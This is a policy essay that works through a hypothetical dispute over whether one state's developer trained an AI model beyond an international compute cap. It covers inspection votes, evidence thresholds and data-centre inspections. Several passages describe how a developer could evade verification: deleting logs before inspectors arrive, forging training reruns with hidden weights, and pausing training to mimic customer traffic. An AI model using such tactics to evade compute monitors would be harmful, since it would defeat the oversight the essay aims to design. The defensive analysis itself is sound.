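A developer might have to reveal less if an independent witness had observed the training. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported. An evaluator who was present during a disputed run could confirm its dates and the number of chips without giving a rival the logs. That confirmation would be worth more than a statement the developer obtained after the accusation. But the pledges are voluntary, come from two American companies, and give no government a right to question the evaluators. An AI agreement would need to specify who appoints the evaluators and what they may tell a foreign state.

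### State B says the model was distilled

On the fifth day, State B replies that its developer distilled the model by training it on the outputs of a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, which a company in State C had published before the cap took effect. State B says this good training data made the model look as if it had been trained on 25 trillion tokens when it had been trained on only 10 trillion.

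Distillation is a plausible answer to an estimate based on the model's performance. It would be weaker if State A's laboratory had reached a similar figure by a method that did not depend on performance. Distillation also does not account for the unexplained chips, unless the developer used them to run the teacher model.

State A should ask for the hash of the teacher's weights, the prompts and saved outputs, the log of the student's training, and a transcript with checkpoints. The technical body can download the teacher, repeat some of the prompts under the recorded settings, and compare the outputs. A match would show that the outputs came from this teacher, but the developer could have generated them the day before. So the body must also rerun parts of the student's training and confirm that training on these outputs takes the model from one checkpoint to the next. If it does, and the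 transcript starts from random values and contains about 10 trillion tokens, State A should withdraw the claim that the student's training exceeded the cap.

The reply may create a new problem for State B. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter teacher would need 1.4 x 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Adding this to the declared 5 x 10^23 still leaves the total under the cap. But if the teacher generated all 10 trillion tokens, that alone would have taken 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP, which is over the cap. State B would then have admitted a breach if the agreement counted the teacher's computation towards the student's total. Negotiators need to decide whether it counts before the first dispute, because developers will choose their methods accordingly.

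The teacher might instead be a private model that the developer rented through a company in State C. Nobody could rerun it without that company's help, but the company's bills and usage records could show how many tokens it had supplied and when. If the company's terms prohibited customers from training other models on the outputs, an innocent developer might be slow to admit having done so. If the teacher were State B's own unpublished model, State A would have to ask for that model's training records as well.

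### Silence and delay

A missed 36-hour deadline for acknowledgement could be a clerical failure and justifies little more than a reminder and a report to the Council. If State B sends hashes of its records on time but needs another two weeks to assemble a working transcript, State A should normally wait. The hashes let State A detect later changes to the records, and a rushed transcript may contain innocent errors that look like forgery.

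If State B provides neither hashes nor records within five days, State A has a good reason to request an inspection of the declared site and the developer's files. It should not wait for a second round of questions, since each round gives the developer more time to destroy evidence. If State A learns that the developer deleted files after the notice, it should request an inspection at once.

None of this would prove that the run exceeded the cap, because the developer may be hiding something else, such as pirated books in its training data, smuggled chips or a military customer. Suppose that 60% of violators and 20% of compliant developers would fail to produce their logs in time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Without the insider's report, State A put the probability of a violation at 44%, and the missing logs would raise it to about 70%. These figures are again invented, but State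 A could treat missing logs as close to proof only if it believed that compliant developers almost always keep and release theirs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that an agreement could presume a party guilty of the suspected violation if it won't cooperate. Treating the refusal as a separate breach, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea, is fairer to a state with something unrelated to hide, as long as the agreement lists the records developers must keep.

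## Deciding whether the evidence justifies an AI inspection

If State B's answer does not settle the matter, someone has to decide whether inspectors may go in. The published proposals for AI agreements differ on who should decide, and they do not specify how probable a breach must be before an inspection is allowed.

### What the AI drafts require

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six. They focused on technical feasibility, so they did not compare how each proposal would approve an inspection.

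Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party may request a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities", and the Executive Council may also propose one after analysis by the agreement's technical body. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. Until it does, officials from a party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, these searches would catch someone carrying out a hard drive, but they would not stop anyone from deleting files over a network.

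The text does not define "credible information". It uses the same phrase for what whistleblowers must provide to qualify for protection, which suggests a low standard of proof, since nobody can expect a frightened employee to prove much. A forensic compute estimate that a second laboratory has confirmed should meet that standard.

The vote is a bigger obstacle. An inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so each has a veto. A version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires only a majority, but a majority of two members is still both of them. The rules differ only once the Council grows. With five members, three could approve an inspection over the objections of the accused state and an ally, either of which could block it under consensus.

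Neither version of the inspection article bars the accused state from voting. Barring it would not work in a dispute between the Council's only two members, because the accuser would then decide its own case, and barring both would leave nobody to decide. Negotiators could add neutral members before the agreement takes effect. They could also let the two powers inspect each other without a vote and rely on both versions' limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state to prevent harassment.

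The short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling before they resort to sanctions or force. But the 24 hours start only when the Council calls for the inspection, and the article sets no deadline for that decision. If the Council delays its vote, a state that believes a rival is building something catastrophic may act before there is a ruling.

An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, offers State A even less. It proposes the same cap of 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate development above 10^21. Each state must "investigate credible threats" and report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. The draft has no procedure for voting on inspections and no standard for judging the evidence. States promise only to negotiate in good faith over a protocol for independent evaluators. State A could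 report its estimate to the Security Council, but State B would have no duty to let anyone in until that protocol existed.

### The test ban treaty's approval vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a closer model for requests that rely on technical evidence. Under Article IV, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), a request for an on-site inspection must be based on data from the treaty's global monitoring network, on technical information that a state has gathered lawfully by its own means, or on both. The network, whose data are available to all parties, monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles.

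The Director-General asks the accused state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the same point. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour. The two states in the dispute may speak but not vote, so if both are members, 49 votes remain, and 20 governments can block the inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. If 26 members were in favour, 13 against and 10 undecided, the request would fail even though it had twice as many supporters as opponents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's stop vote, an inspection would go ahead with the same split.

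The approval vote only starts the inspection. After the inspectors send a progress report, which is due within 25 days, the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. Drilling, the most intrusive step, requires a separate majority vote. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors see the logs of a declared run unless a large majority of the Council objected, but require an approval vote before they entered an undeclared military building.

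Other parts of the treaty would suit AI less well. A training log can disappear within six days, unlike the radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion. No state has to accept two inspections at the same time, so inspectors could not arrive at five suspected data centres together. A request must also rest on technical data, which would rule out one based only on an insider's report, even though the insider may be the only person who knows the site's address.

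Nobody has tested these rules, because the treaty is not in force. A group of 44 specific countries must all ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, had not ratified it or had withdrawn their ratification (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The treaty had 179 parties by then. The organisation preparing for its entry into force still credits it with helping to create a strong norm against testing (CTBTO, 2026). Even if it did, that doesn't show that 30 governments would vote to inspect a powerful state.

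### How probable a breach must be

A council member who votes on a request can make two mistakes, sending inspectors to an innocent state or leaving a guilty one alone. Let K be the cost of a needless inspection and B the benefit of catching a breach that would otherwise go undiscovered. If p is the probability of a breach, and inspectors would be sure to find one, an inspection has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)K. It is worthwhile when

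pB > (1 − p)K

which is the same as

p > K/(K + B)

An inspection is justified above a 10% chance of a breach if the benefit of catching one is nine times the harm of a needless inspection, and above 50% if the benefit and harm are equal.

The table also shows how strong the evidence would have to be in the invented population where 5% of published models break the cap.

| K to B | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 5% |
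|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 1% | None, since 5% is already enough |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 6.3 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 19 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 57 |

A forensic flag with a likelihood ratio of 5 raised the probability to 21%. That justifies an inspection if K to B is 1 to 9, but not if it is 1 to 3. State A's full case, at 76%, would narrowly exceed even the threshold in the last row.

Inspectors may also go to the wrong building, or to the right one after someone has cleared it. The threshold therefore applies to the probability that this particular inspection will catch a breach. If five buildings are equally likely and State A inspects one, its 76% falls to 15%. Without the insider, 44% falls to 9%, which is too low even at 1 to 9.

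Inspecting all five buildings takes as much evidence to justify as inspecting one at random. If missing a violation is nine times as bad as making a needless visit, State A would need a 50% probability that State B had broken the cap in either case. Inspecting all five would ensure that inspectors entered the right building, but at least four of the visits would be needless.

An inspection is much more likely to catch a breach at the declared site. Suppose the records there would reveal an actual breach 60% of the time. An inspection based on the forensic flag alone would then have a 13% chance of catching a breach, compared with 4% at one of the five buildings. With K to B at 1 to 9, the flag is enough to justify inspecting the site State B has declared, but not a building State A has guessed.

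### Who sets the costs

The accuser and the accused will not agree on K and B, because the accuser would get much of the benefit from catching a breach, while the accused would bear nearly all the burden of a needless inspection. Both could apply the same formula honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

K comes mostly from exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because a state may believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes it less secure. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but its data-sharing rule would still give the United States and China all the inspection results. If State A were one of those two, State B could reasonably set K much higher than if the results stayed with the technical body.

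The inspectors' time also costs something. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as feasible now but labour-intensive.

A narrower inspection would lower K. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with their remote monitoring. It also proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, which makes sense for routine checks but would exempt the 350 chips that State A is looking for.

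B is harder to estimate. People who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction may think that catching a violation matters thousands of times more than avoiding a needless visit. At a ratio of 1 to 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. If 5% of models break the cap, every published model would justify an inspection without any evidence against its developer. People who hold that view should argue for routine inspections of all developers, because a challenge inspection procedure would no longer separate suspicious cases from ordinary ones.

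But the breach in this dispute is much smaller than that. The suspected run is 20% over the cap, and it produced an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can already download, so inspectors can't take it back. They might find a hidden cluster, learn how its operators evaded the monitors and prevent the next run, which could be far larger. B therefore depends more on what the breach reveals about State B's hidden capacity than on the danger of the published model. If the developer just let a declared run go on too long, B is fairly low.

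Governments would do best to settle these values before any dispute, when they do not yet know whether they will be accuser or accused. Negotiators need not agree on a number for every case. They could agree, for example, that 10% is enough to justify inspecting the records of a declared run and that inspecting an undeclared military site requires 50%.

### How quotas and penalties change the threshold

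With a limit of 20 inspections a year, using one now may mean not having one later. If V is the value of keeping an inspection in reserve, the condition becomes

p > (K + V)/(K + B)

where p is now the chance that the inspection catches a breach. With K at 1, B at 9 and V at 1, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%, and State A's 13% case for inspecting the declared site is no longer good enough. V should fall towards the end of the year if many inspections remain, since under a yearly limit the unused ones lapse.

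Inspection games, a branch of game theory, deal with this problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and a violator who can count the visits. If State A used all 20 inspections by October, State B would know that nobody could come until January. In the game, the inspector can detect violations only as they happen. A past training run leaves records, so the gap matters less, though it still matters a lot if the developer deletes those records in November.

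A government with something to hide could also try to use up its inspection quota. The drafts count every inspection in a state toward that state's quota, regardless of who requests it, so an ally of State B could request inspections of sites it knew were compliant. The Council could refuse these requests, but only if it recognised the tactic. Reserving part of the quota for each requesting state would be a simple defence.

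A quota also does not guarantee enough inspectors. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the technical body could afford only a few competent teams, V would be high long before any state reached 20.

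Penalties for inspections that find nothing raise the accuser's own costs. Suppose State A bears only a tenth of K, mainly in embarrassment and diplomatic trouble, and values a detected breach at 9. It would want an inspection once the probability of a breach reached about 1%, although the threshold with all costs counted is 10%. Charging State A the rest of K whenever inspectors found nothing would raise its threshold to 10%.

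Charging states for every inspection that finds nothing would probably be a mistake. Fear of finding nothing already seems to keep states from requesting inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a charge would discourage them further. A common fund could compensate the inspected state for disruption, and the agreement could penalize only requests made in bad faith.

Violators also adapt to the rule for triggering inspections. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that inspection games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose partly at random. If State A always inspected above a known forensic threshold and never below it, a careful developer would try to keep the evidence just below that threshold. A few random inspections of less suspicious runs would make that harder.

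### Four forensic findings

A forensic report can contradict State B in different ways, some of which are much less likely to be mistaken than others. The examples use the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Finding | Example | How a compliant developer could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The range lies wholly above the cap | 1.2 x 10^24 to 4.8 x 10^24 FLOP | An old model, inherited weights, or a faulty method |
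| The range straddles the cap | 6 x 10^23 to 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP | A legal run, with an ordinary error in the estimate |
| The declared figure is outside the range | Declared 5 x 10^23, range starts at 6 x 10^23 | A run that overshot its declaration, or bad luck in the estimate |
| No declaration exists | Declaration threshold 10^22, range starts at 6 x 10^23 | An old model, inherited weights, or training in another state |

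A range entirely above the cap supports the most serious accusation. State A's range would be entirely above the cap only if its laboratory had inferred more than 42 trillion training tokens, but it inferred 25 trillion.

An estimated range that extends both above and below the cap can't by itself support an accusation of exceeding the cap unless the standard of evidence is low. It can still be worth acting on if customs records or an insider's account also suggest a violation.

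State B's declared figure also lies slightly outside State A's range. Even if the laboratory's error ranges are accurate, a 90% range will lie entirely above the true figure 5% of the time. If laboratories tested the models of 190 honest developers, they would wrongly contradict about nine or ten declarations. State A should therefore disclose how many models its laboratory examined before it found this one, because a contradiction is stronger evidence if it comes from the only model tested than if it is the worst result out of 200.

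The evidence is strongest if State B never declared the run. Even the low estimate of 6 x 10^23 FLOP is sixty times the declaration threshold of 10^22. An 8-billion-parameter model reaches that threshold at about 208 billion training tokens, so State A's laboratory only has to show that the developer used more than that, rather than tell 10 trillion tokens from 25 trillion. Even if the laboratory had only a benchmark score, with an error of a factor of eleven either way, the bottom of its range would still be about eleven times the threshold.

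The laboratory would have to test the model's general knowledge and language, because a specialised model, like the mathematics model from Prignano and colleagues, can appear to have had far more training than it did. But for a broadly capable 8-billion-parameter model, there would be little doubt about the compute figure.

State A still would not know when, where or by whom the model was trained. The developer may have trained it before the agreement took effect, or downloaded someone else's model and changed it slightly. It may have rented chips in State C, which should then have declared the run. State B may also have declared the run under an unfamiliar project name. Before requesting an inspection, State A should ask which declaration covers the file, run lineage tests against published models and look for archived copies.

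The missing declaration also leaves inspectors without an address. If State A were 90% sure that State B had hidden a run, but the run could equally likely be in any of five buildings, a visit to one building would have an 18% chance of finding it. The visit could still be worthwhile, because an undeclared run of that size means that State B has computing capacity outside the monitoring system, so finding it would be more valuable than finding that a declared run had used too much compute. The developer's purchase and cloud records are a better first target than any of the five buildings.

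### Should forensic evidence be enough on its own?

The test ban treaty allows a request to be based on technical data alone, and there are good reasons for an AI agreement to do the same with published weights. Every government can check the evidence without State A revealing a spy or a satellite's abilities, and State B can't plausibly complain that State A obtained it illegally. Other indicators may never appear, since 350 chips use little power and need few staff. If the agreement always required a second kind of evidence, a small, well-run violation could escape inspection even when the weights were strong evidence of it.

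The comparison with nuclear tests has limits. Seismologists can learn from more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, according to The Korea Times, and their instruments show roughly where an explosion happened. Forensic compute estimates lack a comparable record of real cases, and a model's weights do not show where it was trained. Harack and colleagues note that all verification tools are imperfect and often have to be combined to cover one another's weaknesses, which is particularly true of a tool this new.

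A hostile government could also secretly train a model, upload it under the name of a developer in State B and then demand an inspection. State A should therefore have to show that the developer released the file, for example by tracing it to the developer's official account or verifying the developer's digital signature.

A rule that lets evidence from weights alone justify an inspection could also discourage developers from publishing weights. If State B's companies publish their models and State A's do not, only State A can test its rival's models. State B's companies would then have a reason to stop publishing, and if they did, inspectors would lose the evidence the rule depends on. Negotiators could reduce this unfairness by requiring developers to deposit the weights of every declared model, published or not, with the technical body. Developers would reasonably object to the security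 risk.

Forensic evidence alone should justify opening the records of a declared run if two laboratories find that the declared figure lies outside their ranges and State B fails to explain why. It should also justify demanding the developer's records when there is no declaration and tests have made it unlikely that the model is old or borrowed. It should not justify entering an undeclared building, because the weights don't connect the model to that building. State A needs a lease, a delivery record, a witness or something similar to make that connection.

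### Automatic triggers

An agreement could go further and let some findings start an inspection without a vote. Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed this after a research event in April 2026, where they worked with data on 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their system would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors could visit a site because of an anomaly, a state's request or a routine schedule. Some computing anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

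One argument for automatic triggers is that states do not request formal challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. Syria, which had Russia's support, fits this explanation. But no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention against a country without a patron either, so patronage can't be the whole reason. Automatic triggers are still attractive because no government has to make the accusation, which also reduces the risk of retaliation and embarrassment.

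The researchers leave open how to calibrate the triggers, that is, where to set the probability threshold. In the invented population of 200 models, the forensic test flagged 38, of which 30 were compliant. If half of those flagged came from one state, an automatic rule would require 19 inspections there, nearly the yearly limit, and about 15 would be needless. A stricter test that wrongly flagged 1% of compliant models but caught only half of the ten violators would lead to about seven inspections in all, five of them justified.

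Of the four forensic findings, only the missing declaration looks suitable as an automatic trigger for inspection. It can hold even if the estimate is far off, and the technical body can check its own register without relying on State A. The trigger should give inspectors access to the developer's records but not to a data centre, since the weights don't identify one. The other findings depend too much on the choice of method to trigger an inspection without case-by-case judgement.

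An automatic trigger would shift the political argument from individual cases to the trigger's settings, which governments would have to revisit as training methods changed. But they would have that argument before they knew whose model would set off the trigger, which should make it easier to agree on fair settings.

### What counts as a frivolous request

The test ban treaty forbids "unfounded or abusive" requests but does not define those terms. An AI agreement can be more precise, because much of the evidence consists of files that the technical body can check itself.

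A request should count as frivolous if the accuser's evidence, taken as true, would not amount to a breach, or if the accuser skipped an easy check that would have answered the question. State A's request would be frivolous if it complained only about the model's abilities, or if its laboratory's range lay below the cap and included the declared figure. It would also be frivolous if an identical copy of the file had been publicly available before the cap took effect and State A had not looked for one.

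Abuse involves bad faith. State A would be acting in bad faith if it hired five laboratories and submitted only the one estimate above the cap, because that would mislead the Council about the strength of its evidence. It would also be acting in bad faith if it chose a building in order to see the military work inside, or kept repeating a rejected request without adding anything new.

The Council should be able to reject a weak request without punishing the state that made it, because an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong is neither frivolous nor abusive. Suppose State A relied on a compute estimate derived from a benchmark score, with a range of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The Council should refuse the inspection because the declared figure falls well inside that range, but State A would have done nothing wrong by asking.

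The test ban treaty lists stronger penalties than the Chemical Weapons Convention does for requests that the Council finds frivolous or abusive. The Council can make the accuser pay for the inspection preparations and suspend the accuser's rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council. Losing the right to request inspections would probably deter a rich state more than a bill would. But under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, suspending the United States or China from the Council would leave the other to govern the agreement alone, so that penalty could work only after the Council had more members.

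## Inspecting an AI facility and establishing the facts

Suppose the technical body could not check State B's distillation account in time, and the Council has called for an inspection of the declared site and the developer's records. The site is a single hall with 44 servers of eight chips each, 352 chips in all. State B says that 19 of the servers trained the model and the other 25 answered customers' queries. The technical body metered the whole hall's power during the declared run, but not each server's.

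At the chip speed assumed earlier, 19 servers need about 95 days for the declared 5 x 10^23 FLOP. In 100 days the other 25 could have added about 6.9 x 10^23, which would bring the total to the 1.2 x 10^24 that State A alleges. The inspectors therefore have to find out what those 25 servers were doing.

### What can vanish in 24 hours

In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers kept international inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah while lorries left by another exit. The inspectors still got evidence by photographing the lorries, because the cargo was calutrons, large uranium-enrichment machines that are hard to move discreetly.

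A developer's files are much easier to move. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, so even 1,000 checkpoints would fit on one large hard drive. The developer could send them all over a 10-gigabit connection in under four hours, or delete them in minutes. If the disks are encrypted, the developer could make the files unreadable just by destroying the key.

The servers would take longer to remove, and the observers whom the AI draft allows at the exits would see them go. The developer also doesn't control the utility's electricity bills, the suppliers' invoices or the technical body's own power readings. Network equipment can also be evidence of training, because training on many servers needs fast links between them, while a model this small can answer queries on a single chip. If the same fast network joins all 44 servers, State B should explain why, though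 the operator may simply have wanted the option of using them together.

Staff will remember a long training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 529 people whom Meta listed as contributors to its Llama 3 models. State B's developer probably needed far fewer people, and a smaller group could more easily agree on a false story.

The draft's 24-hour rule therefore protects hardware well but files poorly. It is much stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a host keep inspectors outside for 108 hours after they land, and it leaves less time to forge a job record that matches the power readings. But even with two hours' notice, a host could delete all the files.

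Making deletion detectable would be better. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes attaching simple devices to a data centre's network cables to hash the traffic while the chips work. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick portions of the traffic at random, and the owner must produce data that match the hashes, which it cannot do if it has deleted them.

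That design is still a proposal. A simpler version would require developers to submit daily hashes of their logs and checkpoints during a declared run, and to keep the files for a fixed period afterwards. State B could still destroy the files, but it could not claim they had never existed.

### What the inspectors examine

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Ready to use? |
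|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The most compute the hall could have delivered | What the chips did, and whether others have left | Yes |
| Job schedule | Which programs ran on which servers, and when | Whether the operator edited it | Yes, but weak against forgery |
| Power history | When the hall was busy | Which program was running | Meters exist; reliable conversion to FLOP is still research |
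| Stored checkpoints | Where training started and how it progressed | Whether the files are genuine | Simple comparisons, yes; robust forgery tests are still research |
| Interviews | Dates, places and contradictions | Whether staff agreed on a story | Yes, with uncertain reliability |
| Rerun of sampled training | That the recorded steps produce the recorded weights | What else the chips did | Shown on small models; not yet secure between rival states |

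According to Scher and Thiergart, most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research, but physical access can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if a state let them in.

In this hall the count is 352, which is enough for the suspected run but does not prove that it happened.

The inspectors should also open some of the servers. This interrupts the owner's work, but it can reveal undeclared hard drives, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one altered machine as

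P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of machines that the owner has altered and n is the number opened. The formula assumes that an inspector who opens an altered machine always notices. If 4 of the 44 servers contain hidden drives, opening 10 gives a 61% chance of finding one. The true figure is about 66%, because inspectors would not open the same server twice and the hall is small.

The job schedule should show what the 25 disputed servers were doing, and the inspectors can check it against the hall's power readings. Serving customers usually takes more power at some hours than at others, while a training run draws fairly steady power day and night. If the hall's load barely changed for 100 days, State B's account looks doubtful.

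A violator could imitate customers by pausing the training at night, though the run would then take longer. Scher and Thiergart think power use alone would probably not identify a workload when a state is trying to deceive the monitors. Power use also does not directly reveal the number of operations, because an AI chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Customer invoices and query records would be better evidence for State B, especially if the customers have matching copies.

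Documents can also give the inspectors new leads, as an overtime sheet might if it named an engineer who worked at another site. But Tucker reported in 2002 that the OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing, so its inspectors could examine hard disks only as far as their skills allowed. Such specialists would have to make up much of an AI inspection team.

The OPCW's staff preferred not to hand over interview questions in advance, and Tucker's experts thought people might say more informally than in a formal interview. The inspectors could interview several engineers separately and ask each one when the run started, which servers failed and how they recovered. Engineers who lived through the same failure should broadly agree on these details, which a memorised story may not cover.

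Interviews can be difficult if the host keeps staff away or the inspectors don't speak the local language. In Tucker's imaginary inspection, the host told every worker except the site manager to stay at home, supposedly to give the inspectors more freedom. In a real exercise in Brazil, none of the inspectors spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard. An AI agreement should require named staff to remain available and should allow inspectors to bring their own interpreters.

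### Rerunning a stretch of training

The inspectors can also rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on site. If State B's developer divided its run into 1,000 stretches, each would cover 10 billion tokens and take about 5 x 10^20 FLOP. The inspectors should choose the stretches only after State B has handed over the hashes of its files. Otherwise, the developer could prepare just the stretches the inspectors were going to test.

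Inspectors who use State B's servers have to worry that State B has tampered with them, while State B has to worry that a machine the inspectors bring will be used to steal its code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a compromise called a "trusted cluster", in which the inspectors supply and operate the chips and the host controls everything that leaves the room. The paper lists building such clusters among the work still to do, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

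The inspectors would also have little time. A 16-chip cluster would need about 22 hours to rerun one stretch of training, so they could finish only three if an AI agreement copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's 84-hour limit. If the developer had forged 10 of the 1,000 stretches, the inspectors would have a 3% chance of catching a forgery. The 19 servers that supposedly trained the model could rerun about 36 stretches in that time, which would raise the chance to roughly 30%, but then the inspectors would have to trust State B's hardware. Negotiators should let the reruns continue under joint guard after the rest of the team has gone home.

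A dishonest developer could also supply code that seems to train the model but actually copies in finished weights hidden in the "training data". The rerun would then reproduce the recorded result perfectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking that the code has the structure of ordinary training, in which each change to the weights follows from the model's errors on the data. Reinforcement learning is harder to check, because the developer can't commit beforehand to a random order for data that the model hasn't generated yet.

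*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that a mismatch in a rerun could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. The inspectors should repeat the same stretch of computation, try it on a different machine and then ask for more detailed records, in an order that both states agreed beforehand. The agreement would not last long if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every excuse about faulty hardware would remove its deterrent effect.

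### Managed access in a data centre

The hall may also hold other customers' files and unpublished models, which State B will want to hide and has a right to hide under managed access. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing whether particular substances are present. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings or rooms and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of a site.

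The host must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. It may not use national security to conceal a breach. Britain concluded from its trial inspections that inspectors could be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

Covering equipment would work well in State B's hall. The operator could hide customers' names and screens but leave chips, serial numbers and cables visible. Logging off the computers would not work, because the files are the evidence. An AI agreement would have to replace the right to log off computers with a right to restrict what inspectors can read on machines that stay switched on.

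Random selection suits data centres better than chemical plants. In Tucker's scenario, the host lets the inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. Random selection would miss a single room containing evidence of a violation two times out of three, and several experts thought the method was wrong for that building. They said it works best when the spaces look alike and serve the same purpose, like a row of storage bunkers. Racks of identical servers are similar in this way, and a large training run uses many of them. If 25 of the 44 servers had secretly trained the model, five chosen at random would include at least one of the 25 about 99% of the time, though this helps only if the run left traces on those servers.

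Limiting results to yes or no protects secrets but makes mistakes harder to notice. OPCW inspectors use software that can hide part of a chemical analysis. At the strictest of its five settings, it shows only whether a listed chemical is present. According to Tucker, the chemist then can't tell whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the instrument is working. The experts would rather have done the full analysis with the host watching.

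AI inspectors can guard against a faulty machine by testing it on known cases. Before and after the real comparison, they could load one pair of public models known to be related and another pair known to be unrelated. If the machine gets either pair wrong, its result for State B's model cannot be trusted.

### Comparing the published weights with the checkpoints

State A already has the published file, so the inspectors can bring a copy without exposing anything. They first confirm that its hash matches the one in State A's request. If the developer kept the final checkpoint in the same format, the inspectors can hash that too, and identical hashes establish that the two files are the same. If the developer converted the weights before publication, both sides have to agree on a program that repeats the conversion.

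The earlier checkpoints are more sensitive, because they may reveal the developer's methods. The inspectors can compare them inside the hall, on machines with no outside connection. Following the approach in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, each side could supply its own machine and run the same agreed program, and the two would have to give the same answers. The questions might include these:

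- Does the final checkpoint match the published file?
- Does the first checkpoint contain only random starting values?
- Does the training log match the hashes that State B submitted?
- Does the log record more than 21 trillion tokens, the number at which this model reaches the cap?

Only the four yes-or-no answers leave the room. Together they contain four bits of information, while each checkpoint contains about 128 billion bits. Afterwards, State B keeps or destroys the storage drives while the inspectors watch.

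The two sides have to settle the list of questions before the inspectors see any results. Otherwise, an inspector could ask whether a secret training setting was above a certain value, then narrow the range with each answer. Twenty answers would locate the value to within about one part in a million.

The method also can't prove that State B supplied the real checkpoints. State B has the published file, so it can easily make the last checkpoint match it. The inspectors still need to rerun some of the training to connect the checkpoints with one another.

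### Inspectors and spies

In 1991, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it inspectors and equipment. When Iraq hid weapons, UNSCOM began intercepting the communications of the security units it suspected of moving them. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq for its own purposes. Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied that it had spied for the United States.

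The inspectors had left Iraq the previous month, shortly before American and British air strikes. They did not return until November 2002, under a new UN body whose inspectors were UN employees and no longer on loan from governments. Iraq had used the charge of spying as an excuse to obstruct inspections, but the charge seems to have been at least partly true. State B could cite it against any inspection State A requested.

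Even honest inspectors might learn too much. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an American-Chinese agreement that would require states to declare large training runs. To check a run, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even summary figures might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the figures and analyse them later with better AI.

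Daley thinks this can become a vicious circle. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of espionage. Better analytical tools don't necessarily help, because they extract more secrets from the same data.

Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. He describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

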